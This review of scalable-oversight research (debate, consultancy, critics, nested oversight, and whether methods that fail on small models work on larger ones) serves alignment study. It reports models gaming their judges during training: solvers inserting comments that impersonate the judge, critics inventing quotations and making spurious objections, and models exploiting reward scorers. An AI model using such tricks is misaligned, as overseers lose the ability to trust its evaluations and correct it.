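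These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each but excluded the best one because that person beat the chatbot without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do when overseeing a model on open questions. Participants sometimes believed false claims that were stated confidently. On the exam questions where their combined vote showed the highest confidence on the scale, it was right 81% of the time.

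Sandwiching is useful to funders because it lets them compare methods by how much of the gap between amateurs and experts each one closes. It could show, for instance, that debate is worse than simply chatting with the model. But it requires experts who are still better than the model, and they become harder to find as models improve.

### Present problems with the same cause

Another approach, proposed in 2026, is to study "structural proxies", which are problems in current AI systems that seem to share a cause with a future problem. One candidate is the adversarial attack, in which a change too small for a person to notice makes an image classifier mistake one object for another. The attack works because the classifier has learned something slightly different from what its developers wanted. A much more capable model that had learned slightly wrong values would have the same fault, with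 worse consequences.

Training a classifier to label images as people would, even when someone has altered them to fool it, looks more worth funding than a filter that catches suspicious images. The filter might protect users very well, but it would not correct the mistaken way the classifier recognizes cats. The training would be much harder, but researchers would learn much more from it.

The approach assumes that future models' problems will have the same causes as present ones. Later models may have problems that current models don't have in any form, for example because they understand their own situation much better. Solving a proxy problem would therefore be only mildly encouraging, but repeatedly failing to solve one would be a serious warning.

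### What people cannot stand in for

Irving and Askell saw a similar asymmetry in debates between people. They mainly feared that an experiment would lead researchers to accept a method that does not work. A more capable AI can presumably fool any judge a student can fool, and it might also succeed where the student fails. Negative results also need careful interpretation, since the judges in the first two story experiments may have learned so much from the story and quotations that a debate could add little.

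Training would test the judge far harder than any student could. A model might play huge numbers of debates and keep whatever wins, including tricks that no person would think of. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed a better strategy or gave up too soon. They could not check this from the transcripts, because they would have had to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would believe it. They thought searching for better lies might become practical only with AI systems that can debate well.

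The gap in knowledge was also easy to close, since a judge who doubted a debater's account of a science fiction story could have understood the truth after half an hour of reading. A superhuman debater might know things that the judge could not follow even after years of study, and no human debater can imitate that. Irving and Askell expected findings about which form of debate is more reliable to carry over to advanced AI more often than accuracy figures, such as a finding that debate is right 90% of the time.

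## Tests of debate with stronger and weaker models

By 2024 language models argued well enough to replace people as debaters, and in many experiments a weaker model also replaced the human judge. Researchers could then swap one model for another to test whether judges did better with stronger debaters. Debate's results improved between 2024 and 2026, as we would expect if it only works above some level of ability, but the rules and the questions also changed, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

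### Hidden and visible evidence in 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept Michael and colleagues' setup, in which debaters quote from a short story that the judge can't read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one the judge found most persuasive. Judges became more accurate, which is encouraging because the selection rewarded persuasiveness regardless of truth.

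In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the lone consultant became more skilled. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out a flaw in comparing debate with consultancy. The AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If a consultant lies half the time, a judge that accepts 90% of answers, true or false, is right only half the time, so almost any other format would have looked good by comparison.

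Arnesen, Rein and Michael fixed this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by training a calibrated judge, one whose confidence matches how often it is right. They then trained a model to debate against itself and measured its skill by how often it beat other versions saved during training. Debate was the only format in which the judge's accuracy rose significantly with the debaters' skill. This is still the cleanest evidence that better debaters help, because the rules and the type of question stayed the same while the debaters improved. But it covers only one type of question, and the judge still couldn't read the story.

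Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, removed that restriction for many of their tasks. Weaker models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and problems that included images. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

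The difference probably depends on whether the judge lacks facts or skill. A debater can quote a story to give the facts to a judge that hasn't read it, but a quotation can't give a judge the skill to solve a maths problem it has already read. Human overseers of very capable models will lack both facts and skill, so the mixed results are more relevant to them. At the end of 2024, a funder could fairly have concluded from this record that debate was a good way to get evidence in front of a judge, and that any other benefits were still largely unproven.

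### Success rates across a capability gap

Engels and colleagues had every model in their set judge debates by every other. From the results, they calculated two ratings for each model, one for judging and one for debating. They compared both with a rough measure of general ability, the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The Arena rating is also an Elo score, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

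Engels and colleagues also studied chains in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, a process they call nested scalable oversight. If it takes $n$ steps and the overseer wins step $j$ with probability $p_j$, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Adding a step makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. For example, if two steps each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed 64% of the time. Engels and colleagues looked for the number of steps that made $P(n)$ largest.

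At a total gap of 400 points, debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7%, compared with 13.5% for a party game about finding a secret killer, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged computer code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape, the three other oversight games. Debate's lead is mostly due to its format, because a judge who tosses a coin picks the right side in half of all debates, whereas a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. So at this gap debate was barely better than guessing. Success generally fell further in all four games as the gap grew, with debate levelling off near 50%.

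This is compatible with the more hopeful finding from the same experiment, that stronger models judged better but were hardly any better at misleading judges. If debaters don't become more skilled as models get stronger, success depends almost entirely on the judge, and a judge much weaker than the debaters is usually a weak model overall. On this evidence, better judges would help debate more than better debaters would. The evidence is limited because Engels and colleagues only instructed their models to debate and did not train them to win. A model trained against a judge may find weaknesses that an instructed model would miss.

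### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues reported clearer gains on questions that the judge could see in full. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model from the same company then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

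They scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who agrees with everyone. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong",

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the times the judge gave that verdict correctly, $FP$ the times it gave it by mistake, and $FN$ the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its score for spotting wrong answers is zero.

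Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The 7-point figure comes from a pairing on programming tasks, where the gain was 14 points with the main instructions to the judge and 7 with simpler ones. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. This is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right answers, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

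*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which Elasky and colleagues updated in June, adds three pairings on mathematics. The table gives the differences in points. "Answer alone" means the judge saw the solution but no arguments for or against it. Qwen and gpt-oss are models that anyone can download, and the numbers in their names are sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Macro-F1: debate minus consultancy | Macro-F1: debate minus answer alone | Accuracy: debate minus consultancy |
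|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +18.7 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.8 | +15.2 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +14.1 | +17.2 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.4 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +15.5 | +4.9 | +2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +6.4 | −0.4 | +5.0 |
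| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −5.0 | +1.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes, but the maths gains look weaker because the gpt-oss judge did no better with a debate than with the answer alone. Debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's long defence of its own answer had led the judge to accept mistakes. A funder comparing proposals should ask for results against both consultancy and the answer alone.

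Julian Michael raised a different objection in the comments on the June account. Judges score higher on macro-F1 when they give both verdicts about equally often, and debate makes judges less likely to accept an answer. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random and accepts half of them has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who guesses at random and accepts 90% has 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect would account for about one point of the 14-point gain for their Qwen pairing on code. They also published the plain accuracy figures in the last column, which are smaller but clearly positive in the same five pairings.

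### Which pairings benefited

A large gap between the debaters and the judge did not guarantee success. On the programming tasks, the larger Qwen model solved 73.7% of the problems alone and its judge solved 65.2%, while gpt-oss solved 67.7% and its judge 59.0%. The two gaps are almost identical, yet one pairing gained about 14 points and the other gained nothing. A minimum level of judge ability doesn't explain the results either, at least if ability means solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and still benefited greatly from the critic.

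In the May experiment, the successful pairings were the ones that met both conditions mentioned earlier. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 78% of correct verdicts in every format.

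Elasky and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. They also could not fully separate it from general ability, because the three successful pairings were the most capable ones, and being a good critic or a careful judge is itself a kind of capability. In their June account, the larger Qwen pairing's judge reached the correct verdict 87.5% of the time when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some drop is natural, since the critic probably makes mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. If so, debate works here because the critic is good, and it would fail with a critic that tried to deceive.

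Judges who saw only the critic's first message did as well as those who saw the full exchange, so the back-and-forth of the debate didn't add anything either. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, which led Michael to call the arrangement "a scaffolded grader" and ask for tests in which the two sides really compete. The experiment is good evidence for using a second model to check the first, but much weaker evidence about the contest between a liar and an honest opponent that the theory of debate describes.

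### Letting the models agree

Some judges might do better if the debaters stopped competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, compared two formats on 620 difficult exam questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debate format, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative format, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could change its answer. The main judges were small models that answered about 20% of the questions correctly on their own.

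Judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate. Random guessing would have scored 50%, since one of the two answers was always right. Judges did better after reading two separate opinions with no exchange between the models (57.0%), and best after the collaborative version (62.1%).

The collaborative result is less impressive as oversight, because the stronger models in effect chose the answer. The two models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers it saw. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the collaborative procedure did. The paper assumes that the models are trying to find the truth, and acknowledges that a dishonest model could defeat either format.

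### Debate as a way of training

Most of these experiments measured judges without training the debaters. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, as the original proposal intended. They used a model about as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the debaters and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, which was not trained. The problems were similar to those in an American maths competition for school students.

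One copy of the model solved a problem, and another copy criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Both roles used the same model, so training improved its solving and criticising together. For comparison, the researchers trained one version with the judge but no critic, and another that was rewarded according to the true answers.

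They looked for reward hacking by following how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

Here $a$ counts the right answers that the judge accepts, $b$ the wrong answers it accepts, $c$ the right answers it rejects, and $d$ the wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 74 of those but also 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 79%, but its MCC is only 0.34. If the MCC falls during training while the solver's reward rises, the solver is learning to fool the judge.

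Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and the researchers did not see these tricks late in training.

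The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the true answers as reward. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%$$

of what the developers lost by not knowing the answers. In absolute terms this is only about two points, from three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they call such figures overconfident because their method treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

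After its peak, accuracy fell without a critic and held steady with one. This is the more valuable result because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. A method that stays near its best is more useful to them than one with a slightly higher peak. However, debate took longer to reach its peak, and it makes training more complicated.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

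Kenton and colleagues then handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver now learned to fool the judge much sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, although the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

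This result qualifies the finding that only the critic's first message matters, since a reply may help only when the judge struggles without one. It also suggests that developers can sometimes make up for a weaker judge by changing the rules of the debate. With the handicapped judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver responded with bold type, capitals and accusations. The solver's mathematics still improved, perhaps because correct solutions were still the easiest to defend.

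Another test bears on whether more capable debaters would help. The researchers trained only the critic and gave it the true answers through its reward. The critic learned well when it had to say whether a solution was right, but slowly when it had to convince the judge that the solution was right or wrong. It could evidently recognise good solutions, and the obstacle was getting the judge to believe it, which a stronger critic would also face.

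### Critics that learn to fool the judge

Kenton and colleagues got these results only with the word limit on critiques mentioned earlier, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words. They think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar training experiment in which the judge's difficulties got worse. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They attribute this to the problems being too easy. The starting model could already solve most of them, and the judge could already mark them, so Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to leave room for improvement.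 A critic in this situation has little left to learn about finding mistakes and can gain more by learning to sway the judge.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, but their critic also exploited the judge until they capped its critiques. The cap could therefore explain as much of the difference as the difficulty of the problems. Running both sets of problems with and without a cap would settle this and would cost far less than developing a new method.

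Full training runs are expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated them by sampling. It generated 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution, had a weak judge score every combination, and selected the solutions that did best. Selecting from a larger sample mimics stronger training. On programming problems with no critic, selection made solutions more likely to win but less likely to be correct, which is a small-scale form of reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed the effect.

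Making the critic more persuasive, by also selecting its best critiques, produced no measurable benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the training experiment, in which preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with none. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main test and says that its results cannot settle whether improving the critic helps. Its method can also only choose among things a model already writes, whereas a model in training can discover a trick on one problem and apply it to all the others. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when success at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than success at mathematics did, possibly because the judge makes the same mistakes on every problem. A selection test that finds no judge hacking is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds some.

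### People judging newer models

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues returned to human judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The debates concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate about them and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

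The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, but the percentages for this one imply about 92 judges, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. The rise is statistically significant, but the final figure has a standard error of about five points, so chance could explain why it is above 50%. The judges also started below 50%, so they could have improved merely by becoming uncertain. Debate's final score was nine points higher than consultancy's, but that difference has a standard error of nearly eight points. The result favors debate, and a funder could pay for a much larger repeat quite cheaply.

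Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, they were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident. Developers could perhaps train only on these verdicts, as long as debaters did not learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

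More capable AI judges did not consistently gain more. When judges started with their own opinions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Those two results suggest a capability threshold, but Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers told judges to start from a general belief that was true in half the cases, GPT-5.2 gained only one point, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten. Several of these models could already answer most of the questions, so the test did not closely resemble overseeing a system that knows more than its judge.

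There is also some reason to worry about stronger debaters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people and AI models as persuaders. True claims had less of an advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI. One possible reason is that the AI was more persuasive overall, and if so, the advantage of truth may shrink further as models improve. Nobody argued the other side in those conversations, so debate might restore the advantage by adding an opponent. But the finding makes it unsafe to assume that better arguing favours honesty.

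### Debaters, rules and questions

The 2026 results are better than those of 2024, and supporters of debate would most like the explanation to be more capable debaters. The trend Arnesen and colleagues found supports that explanation, as does the success of the strongest pairings in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Several other results point to the judge. Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were better at judging but not at misleading, and Kenton and colleagues' critic could recognise the truth but struggled to convey it. Judges have also become much more capable since 2024, so they may account for some of the improvement that seems to come from better debaters.

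The rules of debate have also improved. Researchers stopped requiring models to defend answers the models judged wrong, allowed critics to agree, and limited the length of critiques. The length limit is the clearest improvement, because adding it made a failing training run work with the same models.

The type of question may also affect how well debate works. The clearest gains in 2026 came from code, logic puzzles and maths, where a critic can point to an input that makes a program fail or a square that breaks a puzzle's rules. Easy checking can't explain the whole improvement since 2024, because Kenton and colleagues were already using maths, code and logic then and got weak results. But it does limit how far the new results apply, since debate might do much worse on a research plan or a piece of advice, where the judge has nothing so definite to check.

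An experiment could separate these causes by changing one at a time. It would keep the same judge and use debaters from 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each would debate under the old rules, with assigned sides, and under the new ones, with a word limit and a critic that may agree. Half of the questions would be easy to check, such as programming tasks. The other half would have answers that the experimenters know but the judge can't easily verify, such as the results of unpublished experiments. The judge would also mark answers given without arguments, as a second comparison alongside consultancy. Repeating the experiment with a stronger judge would show how much of the improvement comes from judging.

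If the improvement comes from more capable debaters, the benefit of debate should grow from the 2024 models to the 2026 ones even under the old rules. If it comes from the new rules, the 2024 models should do almost as well as the newest ones under those rules, and there would have been no need to wait for better models. If debate helps only on the easily checked questions, the progress so far is weak evidence about how well it will work on the problems people want to use it for.

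Such a study would have to be larger than most of those above. At accuracies around 70%, it would need about 670 judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gain. It would need about 1,340 in each of four conditions, or some 5,400 in total, to have the same chance of showing that the gain is seven points larger with new debaters than with old ones. AI judges could supply these easily. Human judges would need about 900 hours, at ten minutes per judgment. That is well within a research grant's budget, and the comparison would be a better guide to whether debate improves with capability than another training run in which the models, the rules and the questions all change at once.

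## Other training and oversight methods tested across model sizes

Other methods besides debate also seem to need capable models. Researchers have tested several of them on families of models that differ mainly in size. They usually measure size in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, so a 7B model has seven billion parameters. These tests give a funder some idea of how often a method that fails on small models works on large ones, and whether anyone could have predicted that it would.

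### How often failures turn into successes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large ones have it. The paper also applied the word to techniques that make no difference or do harm until the model is large enough. For example, having a model write out its reasoning before answering maths problems only began to help at 68B parameters.

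The same paper provides the nearest thing to a base rate. Wei and colleagues sorted by hand 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Scores rose steadily with model size on 58 tasks, stayed near chance on 25 until GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA reached full size, and fitted no pattern on 40. On the remaining 87, neither model family did better than guessing. PaLM, a later Google family, beat chance on 42 of those 87 (48%).

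About half of the failures disappeared with one new family of models. That is encouraging, but the tasks were test questions, not training methods, and size was not always the reason. A 62B version of PaLM succeeded on 14 of the 42 tasks, although it was smaller than the 175B GPT-3 and took slightly less computing to train. Something other than size or computing had improved, perhaps the training data.

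Researchers also misjudged why models failed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of what a word means in context. Its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size with a different design, but PaLM later beat chance at 540B parameters without that change. Researchers could also have wrongly blamed model size for the early failures of instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as written instructions. This training made models of 8B parameters or smaller worse and helped only at around 100B, but another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different type.

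### Training from human feedback

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Anthropic's models of up to 52B parameters on people's preferences. They then used tests of knowledge, science and reading to check whether this had damaged the models' general abilities. Small models got worse, a decline the researchers called an "alignment tax". The 13B and 52B models improved when tested without worked examples and did about as well as before when given some. In a footnote, the researchers warned that naive extrapolation from small models could mislead alignment researchers.

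A well-informed funder could have half expected this. Four months earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had reported that the benefits of simple alignment measures grew with model size and that the measures did not reduce large models' performance. The trend across sizes was a good guide to what happened, whereas a result from a single small model would have been misleading. Training on human preferences is now a routine part of making a chatbot.

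### Models that criticise their own work

Self-critique is closer to debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise texts and to point out flaws in summaries. When a summary's human author had planted a flaw in it, readers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques.

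The researchers compared five models by how well they predicted people's answers in training, because differences in earlier training made parameter counts misleading. More capable models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which people found nothing wrong rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Part of that increase came from better summarising, but even among summaries that people agreed were flawed, the stronger models' flaws were harder for a given critic to explain. Critiques improved faster than summaries became harder to criticise, so on balance the method worked better with more capable models.

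Small models gained little or nothing from revising their own answers, while large ones improved theirs. If Saunders and colleagues had tested only small models, they would have had good reason to drop the idea. But they also found that models could often tell that an answer was flawed but not explain the flaw to a person, and this problem did not shrink with size. They saw no strong reason to think that critiques would always keep up, and did not know whether the trend would survive reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's critic later had trouble convincing its judge, which suggests that they were right to be cautious.

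### Asking a model to correct itself

A simpler method is to ask the model not to make the mistake. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* on eight model sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. One test question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks which was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that the question doesn't give enough information to tell. At 175 billion parameters, asking the model to avoid stereotypes cut the bias score by about 43%. When the model also reasoned about how to avoid bias before answering, the score fell by about 84%.

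Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to reduce bias on request appears at 22B. The stereotype questions are weak evidence for that, because models below 22B showed almost no bias to correct. The pronoun test is more convincing, because models of every size tended to use female pronouns for occupations with many women, with a correlation of about 0.6, and the request weakened this tendency only from 22B upwards. In a third test, about admitting students to a law class, the request made a 52B model overcorrect, from being about 15% less likely to admit Black students than white ones to about 5% more likely.

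A 2021 experiment had tested much the same method on a 345-million-parameter model and found no benefit. Other early work found that models got better at recognising bias in their own text as they grew, up to 11 billion parameters. As with human feedback, the trend across model sizes was a better guide than the single failed experiment.

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later reported success with models below the 22B threshold. However, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) examined models' answers and internal activity, and concluded that they are not morally sensitive and make poor use of feedback.

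### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model attempts the problems and training reinforces whatever led to the right answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it first tried this on models with 7B and 16B parameters. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive, and neither model improved meaningfully on the AIME, an American maths competition for school students. DeepSeek then saw large gains with models of 32B, 230B and 671B parameters. The 671B model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

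DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the starting model, and advised other researchers to test it on large models. However, in DeepSeek's own tests, a 7B model specialised in maths scored 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version of the same model. Seven billion parameters were evidently enough for a model already trained in maths.

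The training algorithm suggests a reason. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes answers like that one more likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, none stands out as correct, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. DeepSeek's largest model started at 15.6%, which gives it a 93% chance. This can't be the whole explanation, since developers can give a weak model easier problems. But it suggests that a model's success rate over many attempts, which takes little compute to measure, may predict whether training will succeed better than the model's size does.

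Better training recipes mattered too. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists several that started from the same 32B model. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on that model had scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, two later recipes scored 50.0%, and a third scored 60.4%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain from 47% to 50% is about one problem and may be noise, while the gain to 60.4% is about four problems and is less likely to be. DeepSeek scored higher still, 72.6%, when it skipped reinforcement learning and trained the 32B model on answers written by its largest model. So even if a method needs a large model, small models may eventually benefit from it.

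### When larger models do worse

In the cases above, a trend across model sizes was more reliable than one failed test, but trends can reverse. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models are more likely to correct the mistake, apparently because they have learned more strongly what normal sentences look like. Other tasks contained an easier question that the model could confuse with the real one, or correct but misleading examples.

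Some of the contest's trends did not hold in larger models, even though it had covered models whose training compute differed by a factor of 100,000. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that scores on 6 of the 11 tasks started rising again in still larger models, though on many of these tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also saw the opposite pattern in a test of whether models could ignore an instruction planted in their input, where scores first improved with size and then got worse.

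Among newer models, larger ones still do worse than smaller ones on some questions. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a small model that handles images and text beat a larger one on some type of question. Letting both models reason step by step recovered 43.5% of the questions the larger models had lost, but the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases. These cases were a minority of all the comparisons. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems on which small text models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The gap is this large partly because the averages cover only problems that showed a reversal, so a more useful figure is their share of the problems in each test, which ranged from 3.9% to 11.3%.

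Developers can also strengthen a model by letting it reason for longer, but this can make it less accurate on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks designed to provoke this effect, though not on standard arithmetic. Tasks from the earlier Inverse Scaling Prize showed little of the effect. A method that works on larger models may therefore still fail on models that reason for longer.

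The most worrying oversight methods are those that work until a model is heavily optimised against them. DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These were good at picking the best of several answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the model learned to exploit the scorer, and retraining the scorer took substantial resources. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore relied on fixed rules to mark maths and code. For general conversation it used a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

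Bai and colleagues had seen an early form of this in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a scorer on each half, and trained a chatbot to get high ratings from one of the scorers. The two scorers agreed about the chatbot's progress for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the scorer used in training rated the chatbot more highly than the other one did. A funder could ask for this cheap check with any method that uses a learned scorer, though it would miss errors that both scorers share.

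### Sudden jumps and graded scores

If abilities really appear without warning, testing a method on small models tells a funder very little. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has $L$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent. If the answer counts only when every step is right, then

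$$\text{success} = p^{L}$$

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 60% to 80%, it makes half as many mistakes but still fails almost 90% of ten-step tasks. When accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on these tasks rises from 11% to 60%, which looks like a breakthrough. Small tests exaggerate the effect because a model that gets 60% of steps right will more often than not solve none of 100 such tasks, so it looks completely incapable.

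Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became steady improvement. When they kept the pass-or-fail score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, exact match and all-or-nothing scoring of multiple-choice questions. This finding is weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those scores anyway.

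Later work suggests that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two large exam-style tests during training. Performance began to rise only once the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with graded scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, criticised the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to detect jumps. The formula would not count scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models as a jump, though most people would.

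*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) may have the most useful of these results for a funder. The researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed between runs. On longer numbers, the models fell into two distinct groups, even when error was scored on a continuous scale. A single failed training run could therefore be bad luck, and repeating it with a few different seeds would cost much less than waiting for a larger model.

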